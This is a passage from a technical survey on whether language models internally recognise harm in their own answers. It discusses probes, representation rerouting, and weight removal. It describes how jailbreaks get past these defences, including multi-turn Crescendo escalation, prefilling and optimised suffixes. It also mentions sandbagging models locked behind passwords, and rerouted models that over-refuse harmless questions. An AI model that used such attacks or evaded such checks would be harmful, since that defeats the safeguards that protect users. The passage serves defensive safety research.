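| Linear probe, highest value of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| More elaborate probe, highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The linear probe that averaged over the whole input lost almost all of the signal, while the one that took the highest value preserved it but caused many false alarms. The more elaborate probe largely avoided both problems. Kramár and colleagues set all the thresholds using shorter inputs, so different thresholds might have improved the two linear probes.

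Developers can also adapt a probe's training to detection during the answer. They usually have one label for a whole exchange, but most harmful answers begin with harmless words. If the probe is trained to label every token in those answers harmful, it will learn to score ordinary openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's training error in proportion to e^s, where s is the smoothed score. If an opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 3, the passage counts about 400 times as much. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. Combining this weighting with the 16-token average gave a lower attack success rate than either technique alone.

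### The cost of a late alarm

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that its probes ran in under a millisecond while the model generated text, so the software could stop a harmful answer partway. But if harmful instructions run from token 100 to token 500 and the first alarm comes at token 400, the user has already received three-quarters of them.

Pooling adds some delay. In the earlier example, the 16-token average would cross the threshold about 10 tokens after the harmful passage began. Chua and colleagues computed their directions from an average over the first 32 tokens, and a detector that waits for that average can't raise an alarm before the 32nd token.

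Attack success rates may not show how much harmful text a model writes before the first alarm. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped even if the probe fires only near the end of the answer, and acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate. Reporting the amount of harmful text before the alarm would make such results easier to interpret.

A developer can reduce how much harmful text users see before the detector flags it by showing each token only after the detector has scored the next few. Users would hardly notice a delay of 16 tokens. But if the harm becomes recognisable only near the end of an answer, the developer has to hold back nearly all of it, and users can't read it as the model writes.

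## Representation rerouting as a test of the argument

A detector that finds signs of harm in every answer doesn't show that the model needed them to write those answers. Changing the activations is a more direct test. If a model must form a particular representation to write harmful text, disrupting that representation should prevent such text under every attack, so a single attack that still produced a harmful answer would show that the representation isn't required.

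Representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues' method, is the best-known attempt to disrupt harm recognition. But it disrupts much more than that, so its success against unfamiliar attacks is weaker evidence for the necessity claim than it first seems.

### The training procedure

The method needs a harmful set and a retain set. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions write short harmful requests and answers. They dropped any example whose wording overlapped too much with the requests in their tests. The retain set contains text that the model being trained should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, they added refusals of harmful requests to the retain set.

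Llama-3's harmful set also includes answers without the requests that led to them. Llama-3 would normally refuse these requests, so omitting the requests brings its activations closer to those of a model whose refusal an attacker has bypassed. Adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed, and the other has small trainable additions in layers 0 to 20. Both copies process the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For text from the harmful set, the loss is

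rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(original, new))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes the new activation away from the original until they are perpendicular, and then stops pushing. For text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

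retain loss = ‖original − new‖

The total at step t of T is

loss = α × [(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + (t/2T) × retain loss]

where α is a constant. At the start, only the rerouting loss counts, and by the end the two count equally. Halfway through, t/2T is 0.25. If the cosine is then 0.6 and the retain distance is 0.4, the loss is

α × (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.55α

or 5.5 for Llama-3, where α was 10. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

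### What the loss disrupts

The rerouting loss compares whole activation vectors, so along with harm recognition it disrupts information about the subject, the grammar and everything else the model needs to continue the text.

In the earlier example, the activation is (3, 1) and a candidate word's score is 2 × content + 0 × harm = 6. Suppose training moves the activation to (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to the original because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The word's score falls to −2, so the model is much less likely to write it. Rerouting has therefore worked even though harm recognition was only a by-product.

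The new activation may also contain as much information as the old one. For example, rotating every two-dimensional activation by 90 degrees makes each one perpendicular to its original, but a new probe could still read all the content. The model's text probably breaks down because the layers after layer 20, which the training leaves unchanged, can't use the information in its new form.

Rerouting still provides evidence about harm recognition because the trained model must disrupt its activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text. To do this, it has to distinguish the two while processing them, so it contains something like a detector that triggers the disruption. The relevant question for premise 3 is how well this mechanism works on unfamiliar attacks.

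### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. None of the attacks appeared in the training data, although the researchers used attack examples from a separate validation set to choose some training settings. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after rerouting.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 |
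| Rewriting (PAIR) | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 |
| Translation into other languages | 19.3 → 3.5 | 34.1 → 7.3 |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 → 3.3 | 95.0 → 4.9 |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 → 3.8 | 76.7 → 9.8 |

The prefilling result is the most relevant to the argument about output, because the answer has already begun and the model can no longer refuse at the first token. However, the prompt still contained the harmful request, and Zou and colleagues had applied the rerouting loss to requests as well as answers, so the disruption could have begun before the answer did.

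They also looked at when the disruption begins. When they prefilled the opening of some dangerous instructions, Llama-3's activations changed sharply during the prefilled words, from layer 10 onwards. In a similar test on Mistral, with a key word disguised, the change came only after the model had started writing. These are individual examples, but the second suggests that the answer itself can set off the disruption when the earlier text does not.

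Rerouting barely affected ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, which scores instruction following out of 10, Llama-3 fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. Llama-3's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4.

### Later evaluations

Attackers have since broken the method in several ways, including with multi-turn conversations, as *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes. How badly it fails depends partly on what counts as a harmful answer. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested the published rerouted version of Llama-3-8B and graded its answers with two automatic judges. The table shows attack success rates (%) for the original and rerouted models.

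| Attack | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 31.3 → 2.9 | 18.8 → 1.4 |
| Suffixes from a stronger optimiser | 52.5 → 13.8 | 40.0 → 3.8 |
| Direct changes to the model's numerical input | 100 → 90.2 | 90.2 → 29.3 |

For the last row, Simko and colleagues attacked each request six times with different settings and counted the most harmful result. This partly explains why the figures are much higher than the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for a similar attack.

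The two judges disagree most about the rerouted model in the last row. Simko and colleagues suggest that the HarmBench judge tends to judge an answer by its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. A rerouted model often produces this kind of answer, because the disruption may begin only after the first harmful words. Such an answer is poor evidence against the necessity claim. The 29.3% figure is better evidence that the model gave some harmful answers, although Simko and colleagues don't establish whether it recognised the harm in them.

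They also measured whether rerouting affects the same harmful content in a different form. They translated 159 harmful requests and answers into five languages and randomly changed the capitalisation. For each version, they computed

ratio = movement of the altered text's activations ÷ movement of the original text's activations

where movement is the distance between the activations before and after rerouting. They took the lowest ratio for each request and averaged these over all requests. The result was 0.63, or 0.49 when they measured movement by angle instead of distance. If rerouting moves the activations on an English answer by 10 units, it moves those on the least affected version by about 6.3.

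The trigger therefore carries over only partly to new forms, as we would expect if premise 3 were only roughly true. But a smaller movement may still be enough to stop an answer. In the original tests, translated requests succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3 just 3.5% of the time.

### False alarms

Later studies found a much larger increase in refusals of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Llama-3-8B with multi-turn conversations in the harmful set. This raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of questions that look dangerous, from 8% to 36%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than a percentage point.

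Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a different failure on OR-Bench. Their rerouted Llama-3 resisted all 2,000 optimised prompts they tried, but 77.1% of its answers to harmless questions were gibberish. The figure for Mistral was 22.1%. Counting refusals would not reveal this problem, and the rerouted Llama-3 refused far fewer harmless questions than the original.

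The two studies trained their own versions, so some of the damage may come from their data or settings. The results still suggest that the trigger often responds to dangerous subject matter rather than to harm. Lu and colleagues found that, after training, the activations for harmless texts on sensitive subjects were mixed in with those for harmful texts, so the model had not learned a clean boundary between them. High refusal rates also make low attack success rates less informative, because a model that refuses most questions on a subject will resist most attacks on it.

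### Successor methods

The original loss specifies only what harmful activations should move away from, so several newer methods specify where they should go. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepBend, which pulls activations on different harmful texts towards one another so that the model refuses consistently. It also replaces the cosine with a distance and penalises changes to the model's predictions on safe text. When Simko and colleagues tested the published RepBend model for Llama-3, its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 75.4% to 49.1%, while the original rerouted model's score was unchanged.

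Simko and colleagues' own method trains the model using relative distances between activations. On harmful text, the loss pushes each new activation closer to the average of the new harmful activations than to its original value, by a set margin. Another part of the loss separates harmless activations from that average. In the test with direct changes to the numerical input, the method reduced attack success to 12.2%, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge, and to 4.9% when training included attacks on the model's activations.

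Lu and colleagues added a loss that pushes refusals of harmful requests away from harmless answers on similar subjects. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 36% back to 8%, while their strongest multi-turn attack on Llama-3 still succeeded 16.5% of the time. Better training examples and a better loss can therefore make the trigger more precise.

Wertheizer and colleagues train a model so that its activations on harmful prompts are arranged differently from those of another model. The trained model sometimes answers a harmful request fluently and in a helpful tone but leaves out anything usable, for example by describing an invented device. The researchers call this hollow compliance. Because of it, a compliant tone isn't good evidence that an attack worked, so they checked apparent jailbreaks by hand.

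*TraceRouter* (2026) tries to target harm more narrowly by identifying features associated with harm, tracing how they influence later layers and cutting those paths. If such a method left the rest of the content intact, its results would bear more directly on premise 2 than the original rerouting results do.

### Two explanations of success

When rerouting stops an attack, it may have disrupted a representation that the model needs for any harmful answer. Or the model may have learned a trigger that the tested attacks set off, which makes it refuse or produce garbled text. Both explanations predict low attack success rates on the tests so far.

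The trigger for rerouting doesn't have to involve harm. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes models that answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then trained the models with the same kind of rerouting loss that Zou and colleagues used, so that a missing password disrupts the activations.

The results for different kinds of harm are also consistent with a learned trigger. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories and trained a separate Llama-3 model on each. How well a model resisted requests from another category depended largely on how similar that category was to its training data. Training on cybercrime protected against other categories less well than training on the broader category of harmful and illegal activities. If rerouting disrupted one representation that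 all harmful answers need, training on any category should protect against the others. The results for Mistral depended less on the category, so this evidence is mixed.

A comparison with Zou and colleagues' probes suggests that a system can achieve much of what rerouting does by simply stopping when it detects harm. Across plain requests and four attacks, the average attack success rate for unprotected Llama-3 was 32.6%. It fell to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with rerouting, all three of which refused harmless conversations at about the same rate. The neural network came closer to rerouting on Mistral, where the rates were 14.3% and 11.2%.

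A useful control would be to reroute the representation of a harmless subject, such as gardening. Researchers could train the model to break down when giving gardening advice, then ask for that advice through role-play, code or translation. If the disruption carried over to these forms as well as it does for harmful text, the original results would show only that models represent subjects in a fairly stable way. If it carried over much less well, the original results might reflect something specific to harm.

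### Two explanations of failure

A successful attack on a rerouted model is also ambiguous. The model may have produced the answer using representations that rerouting did not disrupt, or it may have used the usual representations because the attack never triggered the rerouting.

Another route is plausible because models often have several ways to pass on the same information. *TraceRouter++* (2026) argues that harmful concepts can persist or re-emerge after a narrowly localised intervention because the pathways that carry them across layers overlap. If a model can produce harmful answers by several routes, disrupting one route will not stop every harmful answer.

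An example unrelated to harm shows how an untriggered mechanism could produce the same result. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studies why small Llama models miscount repeated words. The correct count is readable in the activations from the first layer onwards, but a late component overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, separating the words with commas keeps this component from responding, so the existing count passes through unchanged.

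Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation for multi-turn attacks. After they added multi-turn examples to the harmful set, their strongest attack on Llama-3 succeeded 16.5% of the time, versus 58.5% for the unprotected model. So rerouting could act on the representations that the attack relied on, and the original training may just not have covered them. But Lu and colleagues don't report a version trained without these examples, so we can't tell how much they helped. Retraining might also have disrupted a second route that the first version missed.

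If the trigger did not fire, the model may still have represented the harm internally, and a better detector could find that representation. If the model produced the output by another route, we would need to know whether it represented the harm on that route too.

### An experiment to separate them

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) recommends interventions that separate detection, routing and output. For rerouting, a researcher could start by taking a usable harmful answer that an attack drew from the rerouted model and comparing that model's activations with the original model's on the same prompt and answer. If the cosine between them is near 1 throughout, the trigger did not fire. If it is near 0, the trigger fired but the information needed for the answer still reached the output.

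If the trigger does not fire, the researcher still has to find out whether the model produced the answer by the usual route, which requires an edit that works without a trigger. In a version of the model that doesn't refuse, they could look for the information that separates harmful answers to plain requests from harmless answers with the same subject and format. They would then remove this information from every activation and check that the model can still write the harmless answers. They would also make random removals for comparison, as in the experiments on BERT.

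Suppose this edit cuts the share of plain harmful requests that get a usable answer from 80% to 5% without degrading harmless answers, and the researcher then applies it during the attack. If the attack's success rate also falls from 80% to about 5%, the attack relied on the usual representation, and rerouting failed because the attack did not trigger it. If the rate stays near 80%, the attack worked without that representation.

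The result for plain requests matters even more for the necessity claim. If the model keeps writing usable harmful answers after the edit, and even a flexible probe trained on the edited activations can't find harm recognition, the claim is false. If the answers stop, harm recognition may have been necessary, provided the edit left the content intact. Matched harmless answers can confirm that the content is intact only if they require the same facts and level of detail.

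Such an edit is hard to make on a rerouted model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried to undo rerouting in a password-locked model with fixed changes to its activations. Even changes that reconstructed the unlocked arrangement of the activations recovered none of the locked capability, because the model rerouted them again in later layers. A researcher who restored the activations at one layer and saw no harmful answer might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to write one. The original model has no such mechanism, so it is a better place to test whether the representation is necessary.

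Edits can also make a model behave in ways that it otherwise wouldn't. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a test in which researchers knocked out all but a small part of a model. That part still solved its task, but by a mechanism that the full model does not use. Similarly, a model might write harmful text without recognising the harm, but only after an edit forces it to use a backup mechanism. This would refute the claim that harm recognition is necessary, but the unedited model might still recognise harm whenever it writes harmful text, and a detector that relies on that recognition could still work.

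## Whether context can make harmful text look harmless inside the model

Premise 3 implies that a detector's score on a harmful answer shouldn't depend much on the conversation that led to it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* by keeping the answer the same and changing the conversation. As they added earlier turns, their probes usually classified less of the answer as harmful.

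### One answer, several histories

The conversations came from Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns, with each question building on the model's previous answer. In one example, the user asks how Finland defended itself in the Winter War, then about homemade defences, then about one improvised weapon, and finally how the Finns made it. No message looks like an attack, but the last answer contains instructions that the model refuses to give when asked directly.

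Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five such attacks by hand against the rerouted Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues had published. They then ran the conversations through both this model and the original Llama-3-8B, and recorded activations only on the tokens of the final answer. They varied k, the number of most recent turns included in the input, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. At k = 1 the input contained only the last question and answer, while in the Winter War example k = 4 covered the whole conversation. The final answer stayed the same, so any change in its activations as k varied came from the context.

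The probe was a small neural network that classified each token of the answer separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one probe per model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn prompt-answer pairs from the data used for rerouting. Accuracy on test tokens was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the rerouted one.

These accuracies may overstate how well the probes detect harm. The probes learned to tell two collections apart, so they may have relied on differences other than harm. The researchers also split the data by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both training and test data. They acknowledge that it's hard to know how far the probes capture the model's own notion of harmfulness.

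Another problem is that the rerouted model's probe may mostly detect whether the rerouting was triggered. Zou and colleagues had trained this model to give these two collections different activations, and the probe reads layer 20, one of the two layers where that training compared activations. All five attacks succeeded against the rerouted model, so we would expect little rerouting in them. The original model's results are more informative about harm recognition.

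### The effect of earlier turns

In both models, the share of answer tokens classified as harmful usually fell as k increased. The drop was sharpest between k = 1 and k = 2, except in a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike the harmful examples in the training data. When the context included the full conversation, the activations on the final answers were closer to those of the harmless collection.

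Bullwinkel and colleagues also replaced the whole conversation history with a direct request for the harmful material and kept the answer the same. In every case, the probes classified a substantially larger share of tokens as harmful. So the probes could detect harm in these answers, but only when the context was similar to their training data.

The researchers ran two more tests to find out which part of the history mattered. In the first, they put the entire history into one user message, so that the model no longer appeared to have written the earlier answers. The results were nearly identical. The single message also still worked as a jailbreak in four of the five cases. The rerouted model gave harmful answers in those four and refused in the firearms case. The content of the history therefore seems to matter much more than its division into turns.

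In the second test, the researchers masked the model's earlier answers so that the final answer could not draw on them. This raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations, including one about drug manufacture, but had a much smaller effect in others. The researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence in those cases.

Crescendo often works against rerouting. In an automated test, a language model used it to pursue ten harmful goals, with 20 attempts at each and up to ten turns per attempt. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the rerouted one, where rates ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across goals. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for the same rerouted model, but nearly all their tests used single-turn attacks. The 54.2% figure is approximate because the automatic grader's judgments of success sometimes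 differed from the researchers'.

The evidence about activations is much more limited, because it comes from five conversations, all successful examples of one attack. Without failed attempts for comparison, we can't tell whether a lower share of harmful tokens makes an attack more likely to succeed. The experiment also lacks a harmless control. If a long, ordinary conversation about gardening lowered the score of a harmful answer just as much, we could learn little about Crescendo from the drop.

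### Three explanations of the falling score

Earlier turns may lower a probe's harm score because the model no longer represents the harm, or because it represents the harm in a form that a probe trained on single-turn data can't detect. The context may also make the answer less harmful, in which case the lower score is correct. As the earlier two-dimensional example showed, a low score alone can't distinguish the first two explanations.

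Bullwinkel and colleagues favour something like the first explanation. They suggest that each prompt lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a harmless region from one turn to the next, and the model still represents the final answer as harmless while writing it. They present this as a possibility, and their probes can't rule out the second explanation.

The third explanation is most plausible for the Winter War conversation. An account of what soldiers did in 1939 is a normal part of a history lesson, so a model that treats it as more innocent than a bare request for a weapons manual is responding to a real difference. But a reader can use the instructions whatever the previous questions were. The lower score is therefore an error if "harmful" describes what the text enables, but not if it describes what the user seems to want.

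The researchers judged success by what the answer contained, such as specific materials and a step-by-step method, so the conversation history doesn't affect whether an answer counts as a success. The five goals also included a phishing email and a blog post promoting self-harm, and it's hard to see how earlier turns would make either of those acceptable. The third explanation therefore probably accounts for only part of the drop. Human raters could test this explanation by judging each final answer with and without its history. If their ratings stayed the same while the probe's score fell, we could reject it.

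*AERIC* (2026), which introduces a monitor for implicit harm in dialogue, notes that the same words can play very different roles in different conversations, so ignoring context wouldn't solve the problem.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The second explanation requires a model to represent the same property differently at different points in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this happens with factuality. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then asked the same kinds of questions after various conversations and computed

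margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

summed over all questions. Suppose the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −2, for a margin of 4. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the margin is −2. The probe is now wrong about both answers, but the activations still separate them, and anyone who knew about the reversal could read them correctly.

In the simplest test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. This might only show that the probes had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data for factuality. The new probe worked on opposite day but still reversed in longer conversations,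 including one in which the model claimed spiritual powers. In those conversations, scores reversed for questions on the subject being discussed but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

Two other results resemble those from the Crescendo conversations. The reversal also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written, so it didn't depend on Gemma writing the earlier replies. The change was also specific to the topic, which is what an attacker would want from a series of innocent questions about one subject.

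The comparison has limits. Lampinen and colleagues did not study harmful answers, and they tested few conversations. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it might be small in Llama-3-8B. The model's answers also often changed along with the probe's scores. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0% after the conversation on that subject.

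If the same thing happened with harm, the first two explanations would be difficult to separate. A new probe could detect the harmful answers by reading the direction in reverse, so the information would still be there. But the reversed signal might cause the rest of the model to process the text as harmless. In Harding's terms, the model would misrepresent the harm. The probe could still work as a detector, but it wouldn't be detecting recognition of harm in the ordinary sense.

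### Training on long conversations

Retraining is one way to test whether the signal is missing or has only changed form. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, did this for prompts. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three multi-turn attacks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through a network of fictional characters connected with it, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before the conversation starts. They computed three harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message, one from single requests, one from the final turns of multi-turn conversations, and one from requests that followed several harmless filler turns.

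The direction from real final turns separated harmful from harmless conversations best. The filler-turn direction, which matched the conversations' length but not their content, was less reliable, especially in early layers. Separation improved as conversations went on, and was usually better when the model was given the full history than when it was given only the current message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

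This result is compatible with the fixed-answer results because the two studies measured different things. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in a Crescendo attack are often more explicit than earlier ones, so a probe on the prompt has more to detect. In the fixed-answer experiment, the answer stayed the same and only the history grew. A prompt can therefore become easier to classify during a conversation while a given answer becomes harder to classify with a single-turn probe.

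Harm may not explain all of the better separation, either. Husieva and Alvarez paired harmful goals with attacks and harmless goals with ordinary dialogues, so a direction could partly reflect the attacker's technique. Directions also worked best on the attack they came from and transferred less well to others, particularly to and from X-Teaming. Directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity. At best, this supports a weak version of premise 3, because the signal only partly carries over to new attacks.

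Kramár and colleagues included synthetic multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations that imitate them in the training data for their Gemini probes. The table shows how well three of the probes did on new conversations, compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to classify the text.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
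|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the input | 13.69% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a moving average | 11.37% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| More elaborate probe, highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.58% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 8.58% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

Even after this training, the best overall probe of the three missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones. The second linear probe caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks but also flagged most of the harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds without multi-turn examples, so part of the problem may be calibration. They don't report results for the same probes trained without multi-turn data, which would show how much the training helped.

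A detector can also measure how activations change from one prompt to the next. *NeuroFilter* (2026) does this to try to stop AI agents from disclosing private information. Measuring the change could reveal a gradual drift that no single prompt would reveal.

These three studies examine prompts. Cunningham and colleagues instead score the answer in the context of the rest of the exchange, but their reported attack success rate of about 1.4% combines all kinds of jailbreak, so we can't tell how well the probe handles gradual escalation. Lu and colleagues' rerouted model, trained with multi-turn examples, offers some indirect support for the second explanation, because training could make the model respond to harm in at least some long conversations.

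### Why the harm signal returned in one study and faded in another

Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal was strong in answers to role-play and rewriting attacks, even when it was absent at the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it was usually weak in answers at the end of a Crescendo conversation. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

| | Chua and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
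|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Role-play, rewriting and code framing | Gradual escalation |
| Context before the answer | One prompt containing the whole request | One or more turns of related conversation |
| Harmful training data | Answers to plain requests, with refusal removed | Single-turn requests and answers from the rerouting data |
| Classifier | Difference of means | Small neural network |
| Tokens reported | The position where the average signal peaks | The share of all answer tokens classified as harmful |

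The choice of which tokens to measure could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and a probe flags 60 of them. The answer is 20% harmful by Bullwinkel and colleagues' measure, so it looks mostly harmless. It could look very harmful by Chua and colleagues' measure if the flagged tokens tend to fall at the same position across answers. A detector that stops at the first flagged token would also classify the answer as harmful.

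Even 20% might be a strong signal. The probe on the original Llama-3 misclassified 0.3% of test tokens, and at that rate a harmless 300-token answer would contain about one flagged token. But we don't know whether the rate holds in long conversations. A harmless answer of that length about the history of weapons might also have 60 flagged tokens, or 20%, which would make the signal useless.

Relying on the peak, the highest-scoring token, has the opposite weakness, because isolated alarming words can raise false alarms, according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). The paper's method requires several stretches of text to support a harmful verdict, and the paper reports a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong baselines at a 1% false positive rate. Applying such a measure to both sets of answers would give a fairer comparison than either the peak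 or the share.

The attacks also differ in that one rewrites a single prompt and Crescendo uses several turns, which probably matters. The rewriting attack's results on Llama suggest that a harmless-looking prompt is not enough to suppress the signal in the answer. The Crescendo results are compatible with this, because the share of harmful tokens was usually highest when the model saw only the last turn. The earlier turns may supply an innocent interpretation of the answer that a single rewritten prompt does not. Chua and colleagues did not analyze activations for multi-turn attacks, and they call it an open problem when a model treats both the request and its own answer as harmless.

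The two-detector test of premise 3 could resolve most of this. Researchers would train one output-stage probe on single-turn answers and another on answers from many Crescendo conversations, each matched with a harmless conversation of the same length and subject. Both probes should use the same layer and method of combining tokens. If only the second probe worked on new conversations, a developer could fix the detector by adding long conversations to its training data, but would still have to test it on a multi-turn attack left out of training.

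## Whether a model can write harmful text without recognising harm

Probe scores alone can't show whether a model failed to recognise harm in its own answer. A more direct test is to damage its ability to recognise harm and see whether it still writes harmful answers.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, damaged models by setting a small number of weights to zero. Their main experiments remove a model's ability to write harmful answers and check whether it can still recognise harm. An appendix reports the reverse experiment, which removes the ability to recognise harm and checks whether the model can still write harmful answers. This bears more directly on whether harmful output requires a representation of harm, but the result is hard to interpret.

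### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and then applies to every text, whereas activations differ from text to text. To find the weights that support harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in three chat models and collected their answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each answer, they computed

loss = −log(probability the model assigns to the answer)

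and then gave every weight in the model the score

score = weight × gradient of the loss

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.4, the score is −0.2, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.2 and makes the answer about 18% less likely. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model write the harmful answer.

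Many of these weights help the model write any kind of text, so the researchers also computed scores on 412 harmless instructions and left unchanged every weight that ranked high on those. They set the remaining high-ranking weights to zero, which was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or at most 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

### What happened to harmful answers

The models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Orgad and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. The table shows average scores before and after the weights were removed, for four jailbreaks that weren't used to choose those weights. A dash means the attack didn't work on the original model.

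| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation combined with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Optimised suffixes | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the model complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The strongest attack disabled refusal and prefilled the start of the answer. Under this attack, Llama's score on new requests fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after removal. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46, so Llama and the larger Qwen model could still write a good deal of harmful material. When the attack failed, the models often produced repetitive nonsense, much as rerouted models do.

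Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights are removed. The method does not work for every ability. When the researchers targeted factual knowledge instead, harmful answers deteriorated along with it.

The weights involved in harmful answers also overlap between types of harm. Removing weights identified only from malware answers substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

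### How far the shared weights support the argument

These results support the idea that harmful answers have something in common whichever attack elicits them. Orgad and colleagues identified the weights using one way of bypassing refusal, but removing those weights also weakened attacks that work quite differently. We wouldn't expect this if each jailbreak made the model write harmful text through a separate mechanism.

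The results also imply that the model's activations differ between harmful answers and typical harmless ones. A weight can affect an answer only by multiplying an activation, so if removing it ruins harmful answers and barely changes harmless ones, the activations must differ either where the weight acts or later in the network. The model therefore in some way separates the two kinds of answer while it writes.

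But typical harmless answers are an easy comparison. On harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, removing the weights raised Llama's refusal rate from 2.3% to 70.1%. The smaller Qwen model still answered most of the questions but apologised first in 73.0% of its answers. The weights seem to respond partly to subjects on which models have learned to be cautious. Like rerouting, this makes the reduction in harmful answers weaker evidence of harm recognition.

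Llama's result with 256 invented exchanges is the clearest exception in the table. With 16 exchanges, the version with weights removed scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original's 0.218. The invented examples of compliance may give Llama a pattern to imitate that doesn't depend on the removed weights. The long Crescendo conversations also weakened the effect of rerouting, although they contained no such examples.

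The shared weights don't seem to cover every kind of harmful text. In emergent misalignment, a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, and the model then gives harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. Removing the shared weights before the fine-tuning only occasionally reduced these harmful answers. Removing a different set, identified from the misaligned answers, worked much better. Orgad and colleagues may therefore have found a mechanism for complying with harmful requests rather than for writing harmful text in general.

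### Removing recognition instead

Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to three other abilities: refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked whether it is. The four sets of weights barely overlap. If each set had 1,000 weights, any two would share at most about 63.

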